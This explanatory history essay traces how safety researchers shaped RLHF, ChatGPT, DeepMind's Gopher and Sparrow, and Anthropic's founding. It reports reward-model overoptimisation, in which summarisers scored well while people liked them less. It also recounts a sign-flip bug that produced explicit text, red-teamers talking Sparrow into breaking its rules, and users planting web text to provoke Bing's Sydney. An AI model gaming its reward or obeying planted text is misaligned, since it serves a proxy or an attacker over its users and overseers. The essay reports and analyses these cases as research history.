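One night a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model. The model kept writing fluent English but learned to produce the text labellers would rate lowest. Since the instructions told labellers to mark down sexually explicit text, it soon wrote only that, even when the prompt was innocuous. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

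Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over the team. Its next paper was Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Seven of the nine authors, including Christiano, Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon and Jeff Wu, made up the Reflection team, which was OpenAI's main alignment team at the time. The other two were Amodei and Radford. This time the researchers trained the labellers carefully and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers came to agree with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

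The researchers got a much better result using about 65,000 comparisons and models built like GPT-3. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained to imitate those users, only 43% of the time. Some of the improvement came from writing longer summaries, but most of it remained when the researchers controlled for length.

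They also tested how far they could trust the reward model by training several models against it. Some stayed close to the starting point and others drifted far from it, and labellers judged the results. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually labellers tended to prefer the summaries with lower scores. The same thing happened, sooner and at a lower level of quality, with models optimised for a standard automatic measure based on overlapping words.

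This is the most useful safety result in the series. People worried about AI had long argued that if a system pursues an imperfect measure of what people want hard enough, it will score well on the measure while serving people badly. Stiennon and colleagues showed this happening in a language model and measured how much optimisation it took. A bad summary does little harm and is easy to spot, but Stiennon and colleagues expected more capable systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. They hoped to extend the method to tasks where people cannot easily judge the output, by training other AI systems to help people judge it.

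### From alignment paper to product

Christiano recalls that the summarisation work refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team began to apply it to OpenAI's products, and Ryan Lowe, who had co-written the summarisation paper, came to lead a separate team doing that work. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Leike moved from DeepMind to take over the alignment team.

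Meanwhile John Schulman's team was building WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions. It learned by imitating people who did the same, and the best version then wrote many answers and used a reward model to choose among them. In a December 2021 paper, OpenAI reported that people preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time. Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year, remembers Schulman presenting WebGPT as an alignment project, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. This persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Wu and William Saunders, to work on it.

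Lowe's effort led to InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced in January 2022. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so a customer who gave it an instruction might get back more instructions. For InstructGPT, labellers wrote examples of good responses and ranked the model's own attempts, and OpenAI trained the model on both. In the announcement, OpenAI said its labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That difference in size is slightly larger than the one between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Judged by the labellers' preferences, a modest amount of human feedback improved the small model more than making it a hundred times larger would have.

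OpenAI considered this to be safety work. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), Hilton listed both WebGPT and InstructGPT among the company's recent alignment research. He counted about 30 alignment researchers there at the time and 100 people working on capabilities. In March 2026 he added a note saying that he no longer held many of the opinions in that post. But Ngo thinks the work in the series of RLHF papers differs very little from what a far-sighted researcher who cared only about capabilities would have done.

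OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Christiano believes Schulman's team built it. Ngo understands that it inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher who was on the team around that time described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". The question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback were already in place, and ChatGPT left out the browsing, which was unreliable. UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, according to a Reuters report quoted in a comment on Christiano's post.

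### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

Christiano published his defence that same month. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", because a company could get nearly the same results from supervised training, in which a model imitates good examples. In the comments he said that ChatGPT's effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it on good dialogues. He thought it took off because OpenAI had designed it for the public instead of programmers and made it easy to try, when most people had no idea how good language models had become. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

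Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, found this baffling. He thought RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He argued that good examples are laborious to write and give a developer less control over what the model won't say, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because they said outrageous things. Christiano replied that those chatbots had failed because their underlying models were much weaker.

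Both sides had evidence, but none of it came from a clean test. Christiano said the comparisons he had seen between two of OpenAI's earlier models, text-davinci-002 (which had supervised training) and text-davinci-003 (which had RLHF), showed a real but modest difference. Other commenters pointed out that the supervised model had learned to imitate outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, so it had also learned from human feedback, but without reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore suggests that reinforcement learning, the last step of RLHF, added only a little. It can't show how well OpenAI would have done without collecting people's judgements at all.

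Ngo's main evidence against Christiano is the comparison of InstructGPT with a larger model. He thinks the larger model had already had supervised training, which would make the comparison a direct test of Christiano's claim. However, OpenAI's announcement names only GPT-3, and the InstructGPT paper treats the version with supervised training as a separate model. If the comparison was with ordinary GPT-3, it shows that training a model to follow instructions is enormously valuable, which Christiano never denied.

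Beth Barnes, a safety researcher who had helped to hire labellers for the summarisation paper, raised another problem with its result. According to a footnote by Ngo, she thinks it probably reflects overfitting, because OpenAI had trained the model on the labellers' judgements. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 that this kind of evaluation was "perilous" because it shows only that a model has learned to please its labellers. Their own labellers, for example, had favoured copied sentences. Ngo finds Barnes's objection plausible but says it doesn't change his point much. He is probably right, because the InstructGPT researchers found similar preferences among labellers who had supplied none of the training data, though paid labellers may still want different things from customers.

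Habryka and Ngo also point to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which called itself Sydney and became notorious for unhinged replies. Habryka thought that Microsoft had used supervised training on chat transcripts, the next best method after RLHF, and that the resulting product was not commercially viable. He was relying on guesses by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, though Ngo later stated as fact that Sydney had no RLHF. Even if it had none, Microsoft may just have trained it badly. One commenter noticed that Sydney kept repeating itself, unlike text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, neither of which had RLHF. Sydney could also read web pages, and users planted text online to provoke it.

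OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, the method came to it through alignment researchers, and human judgements of some kind made language models far more useful. The evidence doesn't show whether supervised training on good dialogues would have done as well. Testing that would mean training one copy of a model on demonstrations and another on comparisons, spending the same amount on each, and letting the public use both. Stiennon and colleagues wanted a baseline of this kind for summaries but couldn't collect one because of the cost. Their model did beat a larger one, but the larger one had been trained to imitate ordinary Reddit users, not skilled writers.

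One commenter guessed that RLHF modestly improves a model's good answers and has a larger effect on how often it gives terrible ones, which fits the evidence better than either extreme. Someone who can generate five answers and keep the best would hardly notice the difference, but it would matter to a company putting its name on a chatbot for millions of strangers. RLHF may therefore have mattered more to ChatGPT's launch than Christiano allowed, even if it added little to what the model could do.

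### How much it may have hastened

Christiano and Habryka were closer on the numbers than their tone suggested. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, which Christiano called unreasonable until he learned how broadly Habryka was defining investment. Habryka guessed that the total for 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which would make $10 billion only 2% to 5% of it, and Christiano was probably happy to accept that. Christiano estimated that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. In a footnote added long after he wrote the post, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. All of these figures are guesses about what investors and developers would otherwise have done.

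They also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano was sure someone would have, and thought Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have built something just as good. This didn't persuade Habryka, because Schulman had safety motives himself. He wanted to see RLHF used elsewhere by a team that didn't come out of Christiano's circle. Anthropic and DeepMind don't qualify, since former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and Irving led the work on Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot. A better example is the work of Florian Böhm and colleagues, which the 2019 paper mentions. While Ziegler and colleagues were working on that paper, Böhm's team independently trained a reward model on people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries and used it to improve a summariser. Their project was smaller, but it shows that other researchers had reached the same idea three years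 before ChatGPT.

Some safety researchers also object that RLHF hides problems, because it teaches a model to avoid behavior that looks bad to people and some bad behavior looks fine to them. Christiano answered that developers would otherwise patch the visible faults with cruder methods, and that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study the faults. He also argued that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang, with people underestimating AI for longer and then catching up abruptly.

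The criticism Christiano found most compelling was that safety researchers could have left RLHF until somebody else did it, and worked in the meantime on methods better suited to small models. RLHF was supposed to be a first step, but the next steps, such as debate, mostly did not work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected them to give interesting results with one of the smaller GPT-3 models and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He also said that the strongest case that safety researchers had done harm concerned their part in training language models in the first place, not their work on RLHF.

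## What part did safety researchers play in DeepMind's turn to language models?

In October 2019 Geoffrey Irving, who had built up the OpenAI team that trained language models with human feedback, left for DeepMind, which was then focused mostly on other kinds of AI. By the end of 2021 DeepMind had trained a language model larger than GPT-3, and in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, it described a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Irving was the last author on the papers about both models, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher on the project.

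### DeepMind before Irving

In 2018 and 2019 DeepMind relied mainly on reinforcement learning, often in games and simulated worlds. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, and David Silver, one of its leading scientists, had firm views about which algorithms would lead to AGI. People there saw training a bigger network on more text as engineering, so they paid little attention to GPT-2. Hassabis also doubted that a system could learn enough from text, because words lack grounding. A program that has read a million sentences about cups but never seen or held one may not know what a cup is.

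Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, describes the period in *What just happened?*. Shane Legg, the co-founder who had warned about AGI before DeepMind existed, had recently set up one team to make AGI safe and another to build it. The second team was secretive, and some of Ngo's friends nicknamed it the "danger team". Both teams had trouble recruiting because few people at DeepMind took AGI seriously. The safety team mostly hired people without a conventional machine learning background, and the AGI team was mostly engineers because few research scientists wanted to join.

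The AGI team trained agents to control bodies in simulations. For a while it was building a huge virtual world called Gaia, where agents would hunt and eat one another and perhaps become intelligent somewhat as animals did. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. He spent part of 2019 working with Jan Leike and Miljan Martic to train simulated characters to follow written instructions, using imitation and human feedback. He recalls that all of DeepMind's language work at the time took place in game-like settings, but that can't be quite right, because Jack Rae and other DeepMind researchers published a new design for language models in November 2019 and must have started on it before Irving arrived.

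At least one safety researcher at DeepMind already expected scaling to work. In 2019 Leike gave the safety team a talk arguing that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo remembers that almost nobody except Legg was sympathetic. Leike's date was too early, but he was right that AI would progress much faster than most of his colleagues expected.

### "Language Is Enough"

Soon after he arrived, Irving circulated "Language Is Enough", a paper he had written at OpenAI. He accepted that knowledge has to come from contact with the world, but pointed out that the people who write text have had that contact. They have dropped cups, for example, and written about what happened. A model that learns to predict their writing can therefore pick up much of what they know without having a body. According to Karen Hao in *Empire of AI*, Irving also argued in the paper for making language models larger.

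Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine* that Irving knew OpenAI, his former employer, had built unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, but couldn't say so openly. He could still tell his new colleagues that they were behind, and his strong confidence in scaling could reveal a good deal even if he kept OpenAI's secrets.

### Gopher

In 2020 Irving and Rae began work on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, 60% more than GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) compared it with five smaller models, the smallest with 44 million parameters. All six trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code, so differences between them were mostly due to size.

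They tested the models on 152 tasks. Results for other language models had been published for 124 of these, and Gopher beat the best of them on about 100. Size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising abusive language, and less with logic and mathematics. Larger models were more likely to respond to an abusive prompt with abuse, but they were also better at identifying abuse, which made them more useful for dealing with it.

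DeepMind also repeated OpenAI's mistake with GPT-3 by training Gopher on too little data for its size, only about one token per parameter. Jordan Hoffmann, who co-wrote the Gopher paper, led the Chinchilla research that corrected the mistake in 2022. Any estimate of how much DeepMind's turn to language advanced capabilities should include that published correction as well as Gopher.

Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) announced the model in *Language modelling at scale*, a post DeepMind filed under "Responsibility & Safety". They said more powerful language models had great potential for building advanced AI that people could use safely.

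Irving used the language models for safety research. Other people took over the scaling, and by July 2022 he was leading DeepMind's scalable alignment team. *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), an interview from that month, covers three projects. One used language models to look for flaws in language models. Another, GopherCite, had a model support its claims with citations. The third tried to estimate the uncertainty in a reward model's scores. Irving hoped all three would help make debate between AI systems work.

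### Sparrow

Irving's team then built Sparrow, a chatbot for answering questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) started with Chinchilla and a written example of a well-behaved conversation. They then trained the model using RLHF, with two additions meant to help people judge its replies.

One addition was a list of 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". Raters still chose the best of several replies, as in earlier RLHF. But in a separate exercise, each participant received one rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it and reported whether it had. A reward model learned from these reports to predict whether a conversation broke a given rule. Training then favoured replies that people would prefer and that wouldn't break a rule. With separate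 rules, developers can see which ones the chatbot keeps breaking and collect more examples of those, whereas a general label of "harmful" wouldn't show them what went wrong.

Sparrow could also search Google and show the rater the passage it had used as evidence. A rater who doesn't know how many people are on the International Space Station can still check whether the passage supports the answer. This is a modest form of scalable oversight, since it lets people supervise answers they couldn't have judged from memory.

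When Sparrow gave evidence for an answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. Participants who tried to make it break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations, a lower rate than for the versions of Chinchilla that the researchers used for comparison. That is a good research result, but a company with millions of users could not ignore such a failure rate. Glaese and colleagues said the rules would need a lot more work before anyone used them in a real product.

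The researchers also found that their training could make some biases worse. The rules apply to one conversation at a time, so a chatbot can be biased across many conversations without breaking any of them. Assuming that a particular doctor is a man may be harmless, but a chatbot that assumes this about nearly every doctor is biased. The method also didn't deal directly with honesty. They described their aim as making Sparrow "correct" because a system can give correct answers without being honest.

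Sparrow also bears on the dispute over whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. People preferred it to a version of the same model that had only supervised training. This is a cleaner comparison than the one between InstructGPT and GPT-3, but it doesn't test Paul Christiano's claim about training on good dialogues. Hassabis had expected the method to fail because it "seemed too easy". *What just happened?* quotes him as concluding afterwards that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo thinks Sparrow was important for the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models.

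### How much one hire mattered

Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance at DeepMind". Ngo agrees that it took Irving to bring about a serious effort on language models. Hao gives more of the credit to GPT-3, which she says convinced DeepMind to put more resources into them. These accounts are compatible, since Irving could have made the case and GPT-3 could have proved him right. (Hao also says that Irving's arrival roughly coincided with the commercial launch of GPT-3, but by her own dates he had arrived eight months earlier.)

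If DeepMind would have turned to language models because of GPT-3 anyway, Irving's advocacy can't have brought the decision forward by much more than seven months, the time between his arrival and the GPT-3 paper. His experience may have saved more time once the work began.

But GPT-3 did not convince everyone who saw it. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, and that Google's leaders did not agree until after ChatGPT. Researchers at Facebook asked for similar resources, but their leaders weren't interested. DeepMind moved sooner than either, and its staff included Irving, who had already done this work at OpenAI. That makes his role look more important. But DeepMind had always aimed to build AGI and already had Rae, Leike and Legg, so it could probably have found another advocate once GPT-3 was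 public.

Other companies were building large models too. By the time DeepMind announced Gopher, the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 already existed, and Microsoft and Nvidia had announced a model with 530 billion. Most of the Gopher paper's 80 authors were not safety researchers. Hiring Irving most likely led DeepMind to start on language models several months earlier than it otherwise would have, and perhaps a year or more. It is much less likely that DeepMind would never have worked on them without him. After ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and had the combined laboratory build Gemini. Google would surely have wanted a chatbot by then whatever Irving had done, but it might have had less experience of building one.

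Irving did not fully persuade everyone at DeepMind. Air Street Press' *The case for intelligence beyond language* (2026) reports a talk by Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, who is frustrated that the field treats language as "the whole game". She accepts that a large model can learn the patterns of a complex system from enough data, but she also wants models of weather, biology and physical movement, which she counts as complex systems too.

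His arrival also seems to have made safety more respectable at DeepMind. A former employee who joined the communications and policy group in 2018 wrote in a comment on Ngo's post that researchers had been instructed to dismiss questions about extinction from AI as science-fiction alarmism. According to this person, the resistance came more from middle managers than from the top, and relaxing the policy took months of internal campaigning. The commenter says Irving and other new arrivals helped, as did earlier work by Leike and others. This is one person's recollection, but it describes the kind of influence Open Philanthropy had hoped safety researchers would have inside AI companies.

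### Were language models the safer route?

Some people at DeepMind had another safety argument for speeding up the development of language models. They thought AGI built from language models would be less dangerous than AGI built through reinforcement learning alone. Ngo remembers hearing this argument at the time but not who first made it.

An agent that learns only from rewards will do whatever earns them, and it may find methods that nobody anticipated or can understand. A language model first learns to imitate what people write, so it picks up human concepts and habits before anyone trains it to pursue a goal. It can also put its reasoning into words that people can read.

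Ngo objects that language models turned out to be the main thing missing from powerful AI, so speeding up their development sped up AI as a whole. He also doubts that the argument was sincere. People who feared reinforcement learning should have been very reluctant to pioneer RLHF, he says, yet alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all scaled up language models and then added RLHF.

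The charge of insincerity is weaker than the point about speed. RLHF starts with a model that already imitates people, and its rewards come from human judgements, so someone could reasonably fear it much less than an agent that had learned everything from rewards in a simulated world. Irving had also planned since his time at OpenAI to use RLHF as a step towards debate, and the Sparrow paper still mentions debate as a future method. He may have been too easily persuaded by arguments for work he enjoyed, but that doesn't mean he disbelieved them. He has since said that safety work inside AI companies also speeds up AI. When he explained why he left for a British government institute, he wrote that the arguments for doing such work anyway were often correct but "uneasy to live in day to day".

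Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied to Ngo that the claim about safety has held up. He said things could have been worse in three ways. Today's models could do a lot of damage and mostly don't. They write out something close to their reasoning, so people can monitor it. They can also help with safety research, because they are useful for work that no program can score automatically, such as investigating an incident. Marks thinks all three probably result largely from the decision to build AI from language models. He works for a company that made that decision, but he also said that current models sometimes cause "a medium amount of havoc".

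Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but put most of this down to luck. He also warned that a property that makes today's systems safe may not hold in much more capable ones. There is already some reason to worry about this, because developers now do much more reinforcement learning on top of language models. Marks himself mentions that developers need to design training tasks that models can't cheat on, a standard problem in reinforcement learning.

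Marks may well be right that language models are safer than systems trained on rewards alone, though nobody has built an equally capable one to compare them with. But speeding up language models made the world safer only if those other systems were real competitors. If DeepMind's simulated agents had been close to AGI, drawing researchers and computing power away from them could have been very valuable. If most such projects were going to end as Gaia did, there was little danger to avert, and starting early on language models mainly made powerful AI arrive sooner.

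## Why did a group leave OpenAI to found Anthropic?

In December 2020 Dario Amodei, who had led the work on GPT-3, told OpenAI's staff that he was leaving. About a dozen colleagues left with him or soon after, and in May 2021 they announced Anthropic, which called itself an AI safety and research company. The split came from a years-long quarrel over OpenAI's commercial plans, who ran the company, and whether Sam Altman, its chief executive, was honest with his colleagues.

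### Quarrels before the Microsoft deal

Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal gave the fullest account of the early disputes in a March 2026 report, which To Vima republished. She interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. By her account, much of the trouble was between Amodei and Greg Brockman. In early 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI, the two argued at the house Amodei shared with his sister Daniela and Holden Karnofsky. Brockman thought AI developers should tell all Americans what was coming, and Amodei thought they should tell the government first.

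In 2017 Elon Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked Brockman and Ilya Sutskever to list what every employee had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 employees then lost their jobs, including one future founder of Anthropic. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel. That autumn Brockman suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and he considered resigning.

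When Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Sutskever wouldn't be in charge. Altman promised, but Amodei then learned that Altman had also told the two they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei felt this conflicted with the promise.

They also fought over language models. Daniela Amodei was leading the language project with Alec Radford, and she offered to step down rather than let Brockman join it. At a staff meeting, her brother gave many reasons for keeping Brockman off the project, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Radford was mortified. Altman and Brockman backed down.

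Some of the disputes were about credit. In 2018 Dario Amodei was angry to discover that Altman and Brockman hadn't told him they were going to meet Barack Obama. When Altman made Amodei vice-president of research in November 2019, he told the board by email that Amodei would get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on".

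### Microsoft's money and the sale of GPT-3

Microsoft had invested $1 billion a few months before that email. According to *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, Amodei thought Altman had not been open about the deal. He also thought Altman habitually told people what they wanted to hear, so they agreed to things and found out too late that he had misled them.

Relations got worse in early 2020. Hagey describes a meeting at which Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him, but when Daniela called her into the room, the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis started shouting at him. His suspicion was plausible. Hao reports that Dario and others did at some point take concerns about Altman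 to individual board members, and one board member, Karnofsky, was by then Daniela's husband.

In March, Altman asked the executives to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela of creating bureaucratic processes to get her own way, and she rebutted him point by point.

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API, which let programmers send text to the model and receive its response. According to Hao, Amodei and his allies concluded that Altman had already decided on both the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 while letting people who objected believe they still had a say.

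Amodei had championed scaling, and the group that left was not objecting to it. According to *Gods and Demons*, he thought AI development should be sped up and its adoption held back. OpenAI had sped up development but ignored his advice about adoption when it released the API.

### The departures

Amodei first raised the idea of leaving with Jared Kaplan, a close friend from graduate school, and then with his sister, Jack Clark and a few others. They thought they had to move quickly because their own scaling laws implied that each new generation of models would cost far more to train, so a new company would soon be unable to catch up. "So if we wanted to leave and do something, we're on a clock," one of them told Hao. They evidently meant to train models as large as OpenAI's from the beginning.

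Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that distinguished two kinds of AI company. A market company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling products. A public-good company would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

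OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure on amicable terms on 29 December. It said that he and "a handful" of colleagues were planning a project that would probably do less product development and more research. Amodei had told staff he was proud of their work together and expected OpenAI to do great things. In the same announcement, OpenAI put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships. This tied research more closely to products, while Amodei was leaving to loosen that connection.

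More people left in January and February. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted at least eleven former OpenAI staff at the new company, including the Amodeis. Hagey's count is slightly higher.

### The first $124 million

On 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, which ran the 2015 grants for AI safety research, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested, as did the Center for Emerging Risk Research, James McClave of Infotech and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

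Anthropic's start depended on money from people who worried about AI, though not every investor was known for this concern. *Gods and Demons* estimates that funding for AI safety research connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, rose above $100 million in 2021. Anthropic's first round alone was larger than $100 million, and about four times what Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI in 2017. The comparison with grants is loose, since investors expect to own part of a company. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud, led a second round of $580 million.

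Anthropic said it would spend these investors' money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people could steer and understand. It did not promise the investors that it would stay out of capabilities research, and Dario Amodei said the goal was to make systems "more capable, general, and reliable" and then deploy them, though he expected to concentrate on research at first.

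### The founders' jobs at OpenAI

Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Anthropic had seven founders, all former OpenAI leaders. Other sources add Benjamin Mann, an engineer who helped build GPT-3.

| Founder | Last role at OpenAI | Safety post | Led work on scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Vice-president of research | Yes, head of the safety team until 2018 | Yes, GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
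| Daniela Amodei | Vice-president of safety and policy | Yes, oversaw the safety teams | Yes, earlier co-led the language project |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | Yes | No |
| Jared Kaplan | Part-time researcher | None known | Yes, scaling laws |
| Sam McCandlish | Researcher | Possibly an earlier fellowship | Yes, scaling laws |
| Tom Brown | Engineer | None known | Yes, engineering of GPT-3 |
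| Jack Clark | Policy director | No, though he led work on GPT-3's harms | No |
| Benjamin Mann (disputed) | Engineer | Member of a safety working group | No, but helped to build GPT-3 |

Five of the seven undisputed founders had led work on scaling, and three had held safety posts. Dario and Daniela Amodei had done both, while Olah had held a safety post but had not led work on scaling. Clark, a former journalist, and Daniela Amodei, an executive at the payments company Stripe before she joined OpenAI, are not part of the cohort.

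### Did OpenAI's safety team leave?

*Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, an August 2022 post by Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI, disputes a version of the common claim that OpenAI's safety team left to found Anthropic. Hilton wrote that, apart from Olah's group, the main people doing alignment research at OpenAI at the time of the split were the seven members of the Reflection team. Four were still at OpenAI and none was at Anthropic. Altman and Murati had reviewed a draft of the post, but readers could check the seven names against the author list of the summarisation paper.

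Oliver Habryka replied that this was literally true but would give readers the wrong impression. As he understood it, many people had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety but worked in other roles, often as engineers. When Amodei left, he took a lot of them with him, including, Habryka had heard, two of OpenAI's four best engineers. Others lost hope of doing useful safety work there without him and also left, including Paul Christiano, who went to work independently. Habryka warned that he might be completely wrong.

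Howie Lempel, who said he had almost no inside knowledge of OpenAI, listed the departures by name. The Reflection team had lost its leader, Christiano. Both Amodeis, who had been senior to the team, had left, and Dario had also co-written its summarisation paper. Olah had left too, and Hilton himself had written that most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after the split, even though several members of Olah's group stayed.

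Lempel named thirteen people who went to Anthropic. Four had held safety posts (the Amodeis, Olah and Tom Henighan), and three had worked on policy. Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Mann were known mainly for building or measuring large models. He didn't describe the jobs of the other two. He also pointed out that OpenAI had since hired people who cared about alignment, including Jan Leike to lead the team.

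The popular phrase is therefore wrong about the team, though closer to the truth about its bosses. Most of the people training models on human feedback stayed, while OpenAI lost its interpretability leader and the executives with the most authority over safety. Losing those executives mattered for Open Philanthropy's 2017 bet that safety-minded people could influence OpenAI from inside. Dario Amodei and Christiano, the funder's two former technical advisers at OpenAI, left within weeks of each other. Karnofsky had also left the board by August 2022.

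Hilton soon added a line to his post saying that the count did not give a complete picture of the split. In December 2023 he wrote that his main regret was mentioning Anthropic at all, because he couldn't do the subject justice. He had only wanted to say that OpenAI still had the capacity for alignment research. He did not withdraw the count, but in a much harsher note in March 2026 he warned readers that OpenAI and its leaders tend to make "misleading statements designed to obscure the truth".

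### What the participants say drove them out

In public, the founders first described the split as a matter of research strategy. *Anthropic AI* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a March 2022 interview in which Dario Amodei said his group had been making a "focused bet" on "scaling plus safety" inside a larger organisation. He said they wanted an organisation that would make every strategic decision with that bet in mind. In the same interview, his sister said they wanted to bring the group together to build systems that people could steer, interpret and rely on.

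In private, the founders talked about trust. Hao reports that the Amodeis described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". In early 2026, Altman made a deal with the Pentagon during Anthropic's own dispute with it, and Dario Amodei told his staff that the deal fitted "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". By then he also had a commercial reason to say so. Hagey reports that Anthropic's brand strategy is to present the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals.

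The Financial Times offered another explanation on the day Anthropic announced its funding. *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021) cited two people familiar with the split, who said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment. Amodei's memo supports their account, as does OpenAI's remark that his project would do less product development. The memo is the stronger evidence because he wrote it before he had a company to promote. But the Microsoft deal can't fully explain the split, because by Hagey's account Amodei had considered resigning in 2017, two years before the deal, and he accepted a promotion a few months after it.

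Hao accepts that the founders disagreed with OpenAI about safety but says the split was also about power, because Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. His terms for staying fit her view. He asked to report to the board instead of the chief executive and to have a rival removed from his work, and Hagey mentions no demand for a slower release or a bigger safety team. The terms also fit the complaint about trust, since someone who believes the chief executive misleads people would naturally want a different boss. The quarrels over Obama and publicity are harder to explain by distrust, and they suggest that ambition and hurt feelings played some part.

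People who stayed at OpenAI in 2020 have since criticised Altman too. According to Hao's reporting, which Fortune (2025) summarised, Murati told staff in 2023 that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading them to AGI, and Sutskever said Altman shouldn't have his "finger on the button". Murati repeated the complaint in recorded testimony for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". The Amodeis had said something very similar about him. Murati had gained from Dario's departure, and Sutskever was one of the two men Dario had not wanted in charge, so neither had an obvious reason to repeat Dario's story.

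Altman rejected testimony that he was dishonest, Click2Houston reported, and the jury sided with him and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the jury was deciding Musk's claims and did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the Amodeis. Murati's testimony makes the Amodeis' complaint about trust more believable, but it does not show that distrust was the main reason they left.

In a deposition in the same case, Sutskever testified that when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Anthropic at first showed "excitement" about a possible merger, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The merger could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. If Sutskever remembered this correctly, Anthropic's leaders were willing to consider rejoining a company that had become far more commercial than the one they left,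 once Altman was gone and Amodei might run it. That makes it less likely that OpenAI's turn to selling products alone drove them out.

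## What has Anthropic done for safety and for capabilities?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to do safety research on models as powerful as any in the world, which meant building such models themselves. In the five years since, the company has produced some of the best-known safety research, and it was the first developer to publish rules for when it would stop scaling up its models. It also sells some of the most capable AI systems available, and investors value it at more than $1 trillion.

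### The founders' case

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons why safety researchers need frontier models, the most capable ones available. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as debate, work only with large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. Finally, the company expected that if future models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models would produce convincing evidence of the danger.

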